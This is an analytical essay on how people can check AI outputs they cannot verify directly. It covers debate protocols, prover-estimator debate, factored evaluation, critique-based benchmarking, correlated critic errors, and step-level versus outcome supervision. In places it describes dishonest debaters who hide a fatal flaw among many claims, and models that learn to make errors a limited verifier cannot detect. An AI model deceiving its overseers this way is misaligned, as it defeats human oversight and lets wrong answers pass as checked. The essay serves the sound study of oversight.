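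Nobody has yet measured these quantities in people. Zhang and colleagues report simulations in which one AI model questioned another without prescribed checks. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct first answers unchanged and 15% of its wrong ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones. Haiku's acceptance was therefore good evidence that an answer was correct on GPQA Diamond, but not on Humanity's Last Exam. The researchers suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to check the harder claims.

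### An opponent who points to the error

A random check is unlikely to find the one false step in a long argument, but someone who knows where it is can point to it. AI debate uses this by having two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge, who needs to settle only the point on which they disagree.

In the simplest protocol of Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, the first debater writes out the whole argument. The second either accepts it or names one step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate that if the debaters are all-powerful, the judge can check a computation with about a million logical operations by reading 23 bits. Twenty bits locate the alleged error, and three give the output and the two inputs of that operation.

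In another version, the first debater states what the computation looks like halfway through instead of writing everything out, and the opponent says which half contains the mistake. They split that half in the same way, and after 20 rounds they have narrowed a dispute about a million steps to a single step.

Early theory of debate gave both sides unlimited computing power, which hid the problem that an honest debater might need far more of it than a dishonest one. In doubly-efficient debate, the subject of the 2023 paper, the honest debater needs only a feasible amount of computation, even against an opponent with no limit, and the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument. People would judge disputed steps only during training. Afterwards, users would rely on the first debater's output unless the second objected.

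Human judgements are often uncertain, so the debaters can argue about probabilities. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras imagine an AI system reviewing the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The system leaves out one study and estimates a three-quarters chance that a person would find a clear flaw in that study. If the opponent objects, several people assess the study. The first system wins the dispute if the share who find a flaw is close enough to three quarters.

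The guarantees rest on several assumptions:

- Someone could write out the complete argument, and people with enough time could check every step of it.
- The debaters can predict human judgements accurately.
- Human judgements are right, or at least right often enough that the complete procedure would reach the correct answer.
- When judgements are uncertain, small shifts in them change the conclusion only a little.

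The last assumption is a form of robustness. If a small shift in human judgement can change the probability of the conclusion by K times as much, the judge needs on the order of K² judgements. For an argument of T steps, K can be as large as T, in which case debate doesn't reduce the number of judgements needed.

Chen and colleagues object that debate also needs two equally able systems, one of them honest. The doubly-efficient protocol partly answers the objection about ability, because in it an honest debater can beat a stronger opponent. But the protocol still depends on training that makes one side argue for the right answer. If both systems miss the same error, or neither has a reason to mention it, the judge never sees it.

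### Errors that nobody can find

Even an honest and capable opponent may be unable to locate an error. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on debates between people about physics questions, in which dishonest debaters could often build an argument with a fatal flaw that was very hard to find. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from the same list as RSA-260. A fast test shows the number is not prime, without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater who says it is prime can split that claim into two, that it has no prime factor smaller than some number X and that it has none larger. The opponent knows at least one is false but can't tell which without learning something about the factors. Splitting the ranges further doesn't help, so the parts are practically impossible to check even though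 the whole claim is easy to check.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge, who could learn that factoring is much harder than testing for primes. They worry more about ordinary arguments. A debater can start with any answer and choose a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right, but has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then assumes this claim and chooses another in the same way. If the answer is wrong, ten such claims will probably include several false ones, and the debater can build on them without knowing which they are.

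Honest arguments can look much like dishonest ones. In the physics debates, two honest arguments had around 30 claims each with less than half of the argument written out. In one comparison, the largest disagreement that a judge would have to settle on a claim was between about 100% and 96%. A judge can hardly tell such figures apart, and a single checked claim will usually be true whether the argument is honest or dishonest.

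Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust only arguments in which a random search would find a flaw if one existed. Such an argument has to be short, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to make it wrong. They think many important decisions can't be justified this way. An expert may be right to be 90% confident based on experience, yet have no argument a layperson could check step by step.

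Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, respond by changing the second debater's task. The first debater, the prover, splits the claim into smaller ones. The second, the estimator, only gives the probability that each is true and doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then picks a claim whose probability it thinks is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. In the last round, a human judges the claim. The prover earns a reward only if it correctly predicts the direction of the estimator's error, and the reward is proportional to the size of the error.

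Suppose a prover makes ten supporting claims, one of them false, and neither it nor the estimator can tell which. The estimator predicts that exactly one is false and gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true claim, and it earns little because the estimate for that claim is only ten percentage points too low. If the prover hides the error again among ten smaller claims, the next discrepancy is about one percentage point.

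The same example shows why some correct arguments fail. If all ten claims are true, a dishonest estimator can still say that one of them is false and give each a 90% chance of being true. The honest prover can then show an error of only ten percentage points on any claim, even though the estimator is completely wrong about the conclusion. The protocol can't distinguish this case from the previous one, and it is designed to reject the argument in both.

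An honest prover therefore needs what Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a stable decomposition. In a stable decomposition, if the answer to each supporting claim changes with probability at most ε, the answer to the main claim changes with probability at most ρ × ε, where ρ is a fixed number, preferably small. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies do has a ρ of 4. A conclusion that needs all fifty of its claims has a ρ of 50, which is the worst case that comes from adding up the doubts about each claim. The prover must also be able to answer every supporting claim correctly, not just the main one.

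Under these conditions, an honest prover can expect a positive reward whatever the estimator does. A dishonest prover can't do well on average against an estimator with enough extra computing power, even if the argument is unstable. Unstable arguments therefore lead to false rejections, but the protection against false acceptances holds even when nobody knows in advance whether an argument is stable.

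This method may require many debates and a lot of computation. With a ρ of 4 and five levels of splitting, the honest prover's guaranteed reward is only 1/4,096, although the rewards and penalties in the last round can be as large as 1. Training would need on the order of a thousand debates to produce a useful signal. Picking claims at random, with ten at each level, would take on the order of 100,000. The proven limit on the estimator's extra computation also grows exponentially with the number of claims at each level, and for ten claims it includes a factor of about a billion.

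The guarantee is also an average over many questions, so the verdict on a particular output can still be wrong. It concerns what training rewards, and a real training run may not find the best strategies. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' July 2026 version corrects an earlier definition of stability that had made the main theorem wrong.

The protocol offers little help with checking a long mathematical proof, because a proof usually needs every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using a computer proof checker for mathematical claims and debate for conclusions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

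### When each judge sees only one step

All these methods end with someone judging a small claim, and people can be bad at that too. William Saunders and colleagues at the research organisation Ought (2020) tested what they call factored evaluation, in which each judge sees only one step of an argument.

Each argument was about a film review by Roger Ebert. Someone who had read the review made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, and supported it with smaller claims and quotations. A second reader added quotations that undermined the argument. Judges who hadn't read the review then rated single steps. Some rated how likely a smaller claim was, given the quotations, and others rated how likely the main claim was if the smaller claims were true. At least four people rated each step, and an argument passed only if all its steps did.

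The analysis covers 49 claims, 24 of them true, and 2,722 ratings. Without an argument, the judges could not tell true claims from false ones. With the full arguments, which had about four steps on average, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones. That is 69% correct, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim. If four independent steps each passed about 80% of the time, the method would accept true claims at a similar rate.

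Even this modest result depends on settings the researchers chose after seeing the data. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, so the pass mark and the method of combining ratings mattered a great deal. With the more ordinary settings the researchers used to study the mistakes, 9 false claims passed and 12 true claims failed. Adding a layer of smaller claims raised the best accuracy only from 65% to 69%, and the experiment was too small to show whether the difference was real.

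In eight of the nine false acceptances, judges overlooked that evidence for part of the claim was missing. The researchers also blamed overly complicated steps in eight of the nine. One argument was that a film was about high-school activists, supported by quotations in which the reviewer called them "kids" and "brats". The rest of the review made clear that they were immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but no short quotation showed this.

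True claims failed for a similar reason. A reviewer may spend two paragraphs showing that a film is original or moving without saying so, and a few short quotations don't convey it. The researchers expected arguments with more steps to help in such cases, although more steps can also lead to more false rejections.

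## Can a search for specific errors replace an answer key?

A checker needs only one proven error to reject an output. Suppose a long proof relies on the claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every positive whole number n. The claim holds for every n from 1 to 39, but for n = 40 the formula gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. Anyone who can multiply can confirm the error without reading the rest of the proof.

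The number 40 is a witness of error, an object that proves an output wrong and that a checker can verify by reading only a small part of the output. Marro and colleagues call a field witness-admitting if its wrong answers have such witnesses. Mathematics and programming largely qualify, because a critic can often point to a counterexample, an algebra mistake, a failing test or two contradictory statements. The year 2100 is a witness against the function that treated every multiple of four as a leap year.

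Other errors, such as a false claim that a workable school timetable exists, can't be shown with one small piece of evidence. Scientific papers contain both kinds of error. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tests AI reviewers on errors with a definite location, such as wrong arithmetic or a citation that doesn't support its claim. It leaves out questions about novelty and missing controls, which generally have no clear right answer.

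Omissions can also be hard to find. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI reviewer caught 71 of them, and all the reviewers together caught 93. The seven that every reviewer missed were all places where Litvak had deleted information.

A valid witness proves that the passage it concerns is wrong, although the final answer may still be right, as the 50 mg was. Finding no witness proves much less. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right. If critics expose 80% of the wrong ones, 76 answers survive and 92% of the survivors are right. If critics expose only 40%, 88 survive and 80% of them are right. Without an answer key, it is hard to know what share of the wrong answers the critics expose.

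### Critique-Resilient Benchmarking

Marro and colleagues use witnesses to rank AI models on questions that people may be unable to check in full. They call an answer critique-resilient if no critic in a given group produces an objection that a verifier upholds within a fixed budget of effort. An objection can allege an error in the answer, a flaw in the question, or a gap that makes the answer too obscure to check. The method, Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, works as follows:

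1. One model, the benchmarker, writes a question and answers it.
2. Every other model looks for faults in the question and in the benchmarker's answer. A single upheld objection removes the question.
3. Another model, the answerer, tries the question and loses if it gives up.
4. The benchmarker either accepts the answer, in which case the answerer wins, or objects to something specific in it.
5. The two models debate the objection for up to five turns each.
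6. The remaining models judge the objection. If they all agree, their verdict stands. Otherwise people decide, and if they can't, the result doesn't count.

In one case, the question was about operators, which generalise matrices. The answer was mostly right but confused two measures of an operator's size. It defined the trace norm as the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues, when it is the sum of their absolute values. With eigenvalues 3 and 4, the first measure gives 5 and the second gives 7. The answerer conceded the mistake, and five of the six judges upheld the objection. The sixth, GPT-3.5, voted to reject it, although its explanation described the objection as valid. Under the rules, a split like this goes to a person.

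A win for the benchmarker does not prove the answer wrong, because a correct answer can lose under some of the rules. Judges treat a concession as confirming the objection, so an answerer can lose by conceding too easily. It also loses if the judges find its answer too obscure.

A win for the answerer can also be weak evidence, because it usually means that a single critic found no error. Only the benchmarker looks for faults in the answerer's answer, while all the other models look for faults in the benchmarker's own.

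### From wins to rankings

The rankings come from a version of the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to estimate the strength of competitors from wins and losses. The chance that answerer b wins on question i from benchmarker a is

Pr(b wins) = σ(β_b − α_a − δ_{a,i}), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Here β_b is the answerer's strength, α_a is the benchmarker's, and δ_{a,i} is how much harder or easier this question is than the benchmarker's usual ones. The function σ turns the difference into a probability. A difference of 0 gives the answerer an even chance, 2 gives it 88%, and −2 gives it 12%. The researchers fit all the values to the results at once, so nobody has to label questions by difficulty. They then convert the strengths to Elo ratings, as in chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

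A benchmarker's strength, α, combines its skill at writing hard questions with its skill at finding errors. An answer may survive because the question was easy or because the benchmarker missed an error, and the result looks the same either way. Combining the two skills gives some protection against poor critics, because a benchmarker that misses everyone's errors gets a low α, and answerers get little credit for beating it. But the formula has no term for a benchmarker that misses the errors of one particular answerer, perhaps because the two models make similar mistakes, so that answerer would get credit it didn't deserve.

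### What the experiment found

Marro and colleagues tried the method on eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2. Each model wrote one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics, and the other seven tried to answer it, which made 352 questions and 2,464 attempted answers. Models had up to five chances to write an acceptable question. The four strongest models succeeded in all 44 areas, but GPT-3.5 succeeded in only eight. 271 questions and 1,897 attempts remained.

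Answerers gave up in 78 of these attempts. Benchmarkers accepted 1,201 of the other answers and objected to 618. The judges unanimously rejected only ten objections, sent 44 to people and upheld almost all the rest. Overall, answerers won 1,226 times and lost 671.

The human work took about 90 hours. People judged 186 objections, including those from preliminary runs and objections to questions, so each took about half an hour if the 90 hours cover them all. That isn't much less than the three quarters of an hour that Gonzalez and colleagues' experts needed for a whole proof. People mostly saw cases on which the AI judges disagreed, and some cases needed a second or third reviewer. Still, most of the saving seems to have come from leaving the other objections to the AI judges, not from quick human judgements.

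The resulting ranking of answerers is similar to those from established contests. Its rank correlation was 0.85 with AIME 2025, 0.83 with BRUMO 2025 and 0.82 with HMMT February 2025, where 1 means identical orders and about 0 means unrelated ones.

These correlations are less impressive than they look, because the eight models fall into two groups with very different scores. Four scored between 82% and 98% on the contests, and the other four scored below 28%. A method that separated the groups but ordered the models within each group at random would have an average rank correlation of 0.76. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of whether the method can rank the best models against each other, which is the purpose of a new benchmark.

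Marro and colleagues also replaced the human adjudicators with each of the eight models. Even the weak models mostly agreed with people, and the new rankings correlated with the original at about 0.98 or higher. On their project page, they infer that if GPT-3.5 can benchmark GPT-5.2, human mathematicians can benchmark the next generation of models.

That inference seems too strong. People had decided only 44 of the disputed answers, so replacing their decisions could hardly change a ranking based on 1,897 results. GPT-3.5's job was also easier than finding errors, because another model had already located the alleged error and both sides had argued about it. This supports using people to judge specific objections, but it doesn't show that anyone will find the errors they need to judge.

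### Is finding errors easier than answering?

The method assumes that a model can criticise answers it couldn't have produced. To test this, Marro and colleagues treated the verdicts of GPT-5.4, a stronger model than any of the eight, as correct. By its verdicts, the models' accuracy ranged from 15.7% to 98.9% when answering and from 88% to 96% when criticising. GPT-3.5 was the least accurate at answering but was 95.3% accurate as a critic.

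The 95.3% probably doesn't mean that GPT-3.5 finds 95% of errors. Marro and colleagues also report an F1 score, which gives no credit for agreement on negative verdicts. If GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.4 had agreed only on positive verdicts, the F1 score would be 2 × 0.953/(1 + 0.953) = 0.976, which is the published figure. The other seven models fit the same pattern to within about 0.001. A model that gave the positive verdict every time would therefore have scored about as well. The comparison probably covers only objections that a model raised, not answers that it accepted. If so, the figures show that most objections were right, but not how many errors the critics missed.

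In a larger test, critics missed many errors. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) asked eleven models to judge 888 AI-written proofs that experts had also marked. The best model at rejecting invalid proofs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did so for the right reason only 55.8% of the time. About 90% of the invalid proofs that two closely studied models accepted had faulty reasoning or an incomplete structure. Kong and colleagues think finding such errors requires checking the whole argument rather than single steps.

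On 31 problems that tested both proof writing and proof checking, models that wrote better proofs were also better at rejecting invalid ones, with a rank correlation of 0.78. The weakest prover, gpt-oss-120b, wrote a valid proof 6% of the time but rejected 32% of invalid proofs for the right reason. For GPT-5.5 at its highest setting, the figures were 62% and 64%. A weak model can therefore find some errors in proofs it couldn't write, as Marro and colleagues assume, but it will miss most of them.

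A critic can find more errors by checking in several ways. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, developed 12 prompts that direct a model to different kinds of fault. Under one prompt, the model must try to repair the proof and reject it if the repair is substantial. The strictest prompt led gpt-oss-120b to the right error in 108 of 140 flawed proofs, and at least one of the 12 prompts did so in 137. The researchers tuned the prompts on these same proofs, so the figure for new proofs may be lower.

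Searching harder also produces more false alarms. With some of Naik and colleagues' prompts, models rejected up to 37.3% of correct proofs. A separate check of each alleged error, such as step 6 of Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, can help. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes a system that confirms a flaw before reporting it. In a small test, the system caught all ten invalid proofs and passed eight of the eleven valid ones.

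### Errors that every critic misses

Adding critics helps less if they miss the same errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the chance that two models both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and r is the correlation between their errors, the chance is

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

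Suppose each of two models accepts 10% of false claims. If their errors are independent, both will accept 1% of false claims. This rises to 3.3% if their errors have a correlation of 0.26, and to 4.2% if the correlation is 0.36.

Those two correlations are averages for pairs of models from the same family and pairs from different families, taken from one of Gorbett and colleagues' tests on 15 open-weight models. The models in that test varied in accuracy. Both models in a pair accepted a false claim 9.8% of the time when they came from the same family and 8.9% of the time when they came from different families. Choosing models from different developers therefore helped only slightly, and in another version of the test it didn't help at all. The models judged fixed claims rather than searching a long answer for errors, so the effect may be larger or smaller for critics.

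A unanimous panel can also be wrong more often than its size suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) finds that nine AI judges carried about as much information as two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would all be wrong on fewer than one, on average. The judges in Critique-Resilient Benchmarking settle most objections by unanimous vote, so they could have the same problem.

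Marro and colleagues looked for wrong answers that had survived criticism by comparing the surviving answers to the same question. If two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, even if nobody knows which. GPT-5.4 found contradictions in 160 of 3,779 pairs, or 4.23%. The rate was 14.5% to 18.3% for pairs that included an answer from GPT-3.5, but it found only three contradictions in 1,570 pairs among the four strongest models. Marro and colleagues take this as a sign that fewer wrong answers survive as the critics get stronger.

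The strongest models may have made few errors on these questions, or they may have made the same errors, which wouldn't appear as contradictions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that shared mistakes are common. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors. The 4.23% is therefore not an estimate of how many surviving answers are wrong.

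Using GPT-5.4 as a stand-in for the truth introduces a related bias. Kim and colleagues found that a model in this role gives too much credit to less accurate models, because it marks their answers correct when they share its mistakes. GPT-5.4's greater strength is a good reason to choose it, but doesn't remove this bias. Having experts grade a sample of complete answers would have been a better test, and was probably feasible, because the published sample questions resemble graduate coursework, such as finding the singular points of a given curve.

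Marro and colleagues accept that an answer can survive criticism and still be wrong, and that better critics may refute answers that today's critics cannot. They reply that ordinary benchmarks also rely on imperfect measures of correctness, and that their method at least makes this weakness explicit. The many wrong reference answers in FrontierMath support their claim about ordinary benchmarks.

They also acknowledge that they tested only mathematics, and they warn against using the method for ethics, creative writing or policy analysis, where errors may have no witnesses. They add that models could learn to make errors that a limited verifier can't detect. The newest of the eight models dates from December 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since. A larger mathematics benchmark based on the method is under way. It may show whether the method can separate models that rarely make mistakes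 on one another's questions.

### Refuting claims to choose between answers

A search for errors can also help a single model choose among its own answers. A common method is to have the model solve a problem many times and take the most frequent answer. *Claim-Level Reliability Assessment for Efficient Test-Time Reasoning* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead gives more weight to solutions whose claims survive an attempt to refute them.

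The model solves the problem 32 times. After each solution, it lists five intermediate claims that would undermine the answer if they were false. In a separate request, the same model is given only the problem and the five claims, and looks for a counterexample, a contradiction or another decisive flaw in each claim. The solution gets a weight of s⁵, where s is the share of its claims that survive this check. The method adds up the weights of the solutions that reach each answer and picks the answer with the highest total.

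A solution with none of its five claims refuted has a weight of 1. One refuted claim lowers this to 0.33, and two lower it to 0.08. Suppose five solutions with two refuted claims each give one answer, and three solutions with one refuted claim each give another. The total weights are 0.39 and 0.98, so the minority answer wins.

Xu and colleagues tested four models on four sets of mathematics problems with known answers. They compared the method with a majority vote over 64 solutions, which takes the same number of requests. They measured computation by the number of tokens, or word fragments, that the model generates.

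| Model | Change in accuracy, in percentage points | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B-it | +7.1 to +12.1 | +22.2% to +47.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −0.4 to +4.7 | −39.8% to −36.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0 to +2.6 | −14.5% to −0.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.4 to +5.0 | −23.7% to −21.6% |

The improvement comes from the attempts at refutation. For GPT-OSS-20B, weighting the 32 solutions raised accuracy by 4.5 to 7.0 points over a simple majority vote on the same solutions. Asking for the claims without trying to refute them made individual solutions slightly less accurate. Checking three claims per solution was better than checking one on all four problem sets, and checking five was better than checking three on three of the four sets.

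Xu and colleagues compared the chosen answers with an answer key, so their results are more direct evidence for searching for errors than the contest correlations are. But the method can only choose among answers that the model has already produced. When GPT-OSS-20B's majority answer was wrong but at least one solution was right, the method picked the right answer only 16% to 48% of the time, depending on the problems and the number of solutions.

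A solution can also get a high weight despite containing errors. The same model writes and attacks the claims, so it may make the same mistake twice. Nothing ensures that the five claims together imply the answer. If the program can't parse a verdict, it counts the claim as not refuted, so a formatting error can make a solution look more reliable.

On Apex-shortlist, the hardest of the four problem sets, the weighting raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 18% to 24%. About three quarters of the chosen answers were still wrong, even though each had more support from surviving claims than any other answer the model produced.

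## How much more do step labels reveal than the final answer?

Xu and colleagues' method works without labels. But a developer who trains a model to solve problems or judge solutions must choose whether to give feedback by labelling only the final answers or every step.

Suppose a solution has H steps. Let R be 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let r_t be 1 if step t is valid and 0 if it isn't. With outcome supervision, the learner gets many solutions, including all their steps, and the value of R for each solution. With process supervision, it also gets r₁ to r_H for each solution.

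The information that step labels add about a single solution can be measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. Suppose solutions have ten steps, and the first error in a wrong solution is equally likely to be at any step. If half of the solutions are wrong, learning whether the final answer is correct gives 1 bit, and learning the position of the first error adds 1.7 bits on average. If 95% are wrong, learning whether the final answer is correct gives only 0.3 bits, because a failure was likely anyway, while the position adds 3.2 bits. Step labels therefore add the most information on hard problems, where most solutions are wrong.

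### The 2023 comparison

The best-known experiment on this question is in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). Researchers at OpenAI had a version of GPT-4 write 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems from MATH, a set of competition questions. They trained two reward models, one on final answers and the other on step labels. Each reward model scored the solutions to a problem, and a program checked the final answer of the highest-scoring one.

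Labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, usually stopping at the first negative one. The training set, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The researchers mostly showed them solutions that the current reward model rated highly but that had a wrong final answer. In a later simulation, choosing solutions this way made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient.

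The process-supervised model scored a solution by multiplying its probabilities that each step was correct. It chose a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems. The outcome-supervised model did only slightly better than a majority vote among the solutions, and it fell further behind the process-supervised model as the number of solutions rose. On 234 questions from newer exams, with 100 solutions to each, the process-supervised model chose a right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome-supervised model and 61.3% for a majority vote.

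Lightman and colleagues acknowledge that this wasn't a like-for-like comparison. The outcome-supervised model was trained on a set about ten times as large, made up of solutions drawn at random instead of picked to fool a reward model. Some of its labels were also misleading, because a solution with the right answer counted as correct even if its reasoning was wrong.

They therefore ran a controlled version with smaller models, in which the large process-supervised model replaced the human labellers. They trained three kinds of reward model on the same solutions: one with step labels, one with the large model's verdict on each whole solution, and one with only a check of the final answer. Step labels gave the best results at every amount of data, but verdicts on whole solutions were also noticeably better than final-answer checks.

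How much more step labels reveal depends on the baseline. Final-answer checks miss both lucky answers, which are right answers reached by faulty reasoning, and the location of errors, so step labels add both. A sound verdict on the whole solution already exposes lucky answers, so step labels add only the location of errors. Lightman and colleagues prefer the comparison with whole-solution verdicts because they think MATH may exaggerate the problem of lucky answers, but they invite readers to decide. For someone checking AI outputs, the comparison with final-answer checks is at least as relevant, since lucky answers are common on many kinds of question.

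The size of the advantage also depends on the amount of data. Uesato and colleagues found in 2022 that both kinds of supervision led to similar accuracy on grade-school mathematics. Lightman and colleagues think this is because that experiment used few step labels. In their own results, a small number of step labels worked about as well as a large number of outcome labels.

In 2023, Lightman and colleagues trained only the reward model, not the model that wrote the solutions. Developers now commonly train the model that writes the solutions by rewarding final answers that a program can check. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) describes this practice as a core driver of progress in reasoning models.

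General-purpose models have also become good at judging steps. ProcessBench tests whether a judge can find the first error in a mathematical solution, or recognise that there is none. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on PRM800K scores 56.5 out of 100. GPT-5.4-Instruct scores 79.4 with only a prompt. The comparison is better evidence of progress in the underlying models than of the value of the labels, but it means a developer no longer needs 800,000 human verdicts to get a decent judge of steps.

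### When totals are enough

A café customer has three old bills: £7 for coffee and cake, £5 for coffee and a biscuit, and £6 for tea and cake. The bills don't give the price of any single item, but if prices are fixed, tea and a biscuit must cost £6 + £5 − £7 = £4.

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves a general version of this for learning from a fixed set of past attempts. Each attempt is a sequence of states and actions. Each action earns a reward, but outcome supervision reveals only the total. The learner estimates step rewards whose sums match the known totals as closely as possible. It can then use those estimates in any training method that needs a reward for each step.

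The estimates for individual steps can be wrong as long as they add up to good totals for the behaviour the learner might adopt, just as the customer can work out the price of tea and a biscuit together without knowing what either costs.

The result depends on coverage, which here means that the data contain the situations that matter often enough, not that the claims cover the conclusion. Let C be the largest ratio, across all states and actions, of how often the new behaviour takes an action in a state to how often the data contain that action in that state. For a given accuracy, the number of attempts needed grows at most in proportion to H³ × C, apart from a term for the variety of reward functions under consideration.

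Earlier analyses often needed the data to cover whole sequences, which is far more demanding. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two options each, and the state doesn't depend on earlier choices. If the choices in the data are random, each correct option appears in half of the attempts, so C is 2, but the complete correct sequence appears only about once in a million attempts. Jia and colleagues show that C is the figure that matters, even when the learner sees only totals.

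One paper concludes that outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, up to polynomial factors in the number of steps, H. These factors can be large, since H³ is 8,000 for 20 steps, but this comes from a worst-case guarantee and the factor may be far smaller for real tasks.

A larger difficulty is that final-answer scores help to work out the value of each step only if a step is worth the same whatever came before it. When a language model writes a solution, the state at each step is normally the whole text so far, so almost every solution passes through states that no other solution contains. Jia and colleagues note this when they apply their theorem to a method for training on preferences. For models that write one token at a time, data that covers the states must essentially cover whole sequences, and the advantage of their result disappears.

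### How the signal fades

In *The Critical Horizon*, Emadi (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In Emadi's analysis, the number of final verdicts needed to tell whether step t is good or bad depends on two quantities.

The signal strength Δ² measures how differently a good step and a bad step leave the work. For example, if a good step leaves it in order 72% of the time and a bad one 50% of the time, Δ² is about 0.2. The contraction rate η is the largest share of this difference that can survive one further step. After H − t further steps, at most η^(H−t) × Δ² is left, and a reliable test needs at least roughly

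n = 1 / (η^(H−t) × Δ²)

final verdicts. Solving for the distance gives what Emadi calls the critical horizon, the furthest a step can be from the end if n verdicts are to reveal its quality:

H_crit ≈ ln(n × Δ²) / ln(1/η).

Emadi's main example is a chip factory with 50 stages and 10,000 test wafers, but the arithmetic is the same for a 50-step argument. With a signal strength of 0.2, n × Δ² is 2,000, and its natural logarithm is 7.60. If η is 0.85, ln(1/η) is 0.163 and the horizon is about 47 steps, so the final tests can't reliably assess the first few stages. If η is 0.90, the horizon is about 72 steps and final tests alone may be enough.

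More samples help very little. At a rate of 0.85, doubling the number of samples extends the horizon by about four steps, and reaching 100 steps back from the end would take about 57 million samples.

Continuing many times from the same partial solution doesn't solve the problem either, because the continuations tend to succeed or fail together. If their results have a correlation of 0.2, any number of continuations gives at most as much information as five independent ones. In Emadi's test on grade-school mathematics, the correlation was about 0.49, so the limit was about two.

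In a simple case, a contraction rate might come from errors that ruin a solution for good. If each step has a 15% chance of introducing such an error, η is 0.85. Only about 3 in 10,000 solutions with 50 steps succeed, so almost every final verdict is "wrong" whether the first step was good or bad. If the chance is only 1% per step, η is 0.99 and the horizon is about 750 steps. For a solver like this, final answers reveal little about early steps mainly when the solver is poor or the solution is very long.

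The signal can also fade because later steps repair earlier mistakes, so that the final answer no longer depends on them.

The two theories differ mainly in what they assume about coverage. Jia and colleagues' guarantee is useful only if C stays moderate. Emadi argues that C grows exponentially with length in long processes where each step may fail, which would make the number of attempts grow exponentially too.

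The goals also differ, since Jia and colleagues want to find behaviour that earns a high total, while Emadi wants to tell a good step from a bad one. Emadi's limit applies to tests that use only the final verdicts. A learner that recognises the same step in many solutions could combine what it learns from them, as the customer does with the bills.

Real reasoning probably lies in between. Two solutions rarely use the same wording, but they often share a calculation or a lemma, and a capable model may recognise it. Neither proof shows how much this helps. The contraction rates of 0.85 and 0.90 are also illustrative. Emadi tested the predicted horizon on artificial chains with a known rate, and the accuracy of locating the cause fell to chance at or before the predicted distance.

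### Where to put the checkpoints

If final answers can't reveal the quality of early steps, the obvious remedy is to check some steps directly. With a checkpoint at step 25 of a 50-step argument, the signal from step 1 can be lost over only 24 further steps instead of 49. The hardest step to assess is then the one furthest from its next checkpoint.

If every step loses the signal at the same rate, even spacing is best for that hardest step. With m evenly spaced checkpoints in an argument of H steps, the longest stretch is H/(m + 1) steps, rounded up. For a 200-step argument with a horizon of 47, four checkpoints, such as after steps 40, 80, 120 and 160, are enough to keep every stretch within the horizon. In a simulation with 20 steps and three checkpoints, even spacing gave 40–47% less worst-case error than placing the checkpoints randomly or crowding them near one end.

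Parts that lose the signal faster need more checkpoints. Emadi proves that the optimal placement puts each checkpoint as far along as the available samples allow. With 10,000 samples and a signal strength of 0.2, this means a checkpoint about every 21 steps where η is 0.7 and every 72 steps where it is 0.9.

Long arguments still need many checkpoints, because the number of samples needed grows exponentially with length unless the number of checkpoints grows nearly in proportion to the number of steps.

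### An average step or every step

A developer who has step labels must choose how to turn them into a reward. Adding them up rewards a high share of correct steps, but a proof needs every step to be correct. Suppose one solver makes exactly one fatal mistake in every 100-step proof, so it gets 99% of its steps right but never produces a valid proof. Another writes a perfect proof 90% of the time and nonsense otherwise, so 90% of its steps are right and 90% of its proofs are valid. A reward for the average step favours the first solver.

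Among 50 model-written solutions to grade-school problems, 16% reached a wrong answer despite an average step score of at least 0.8. Emadi calls this the objective mismatch.

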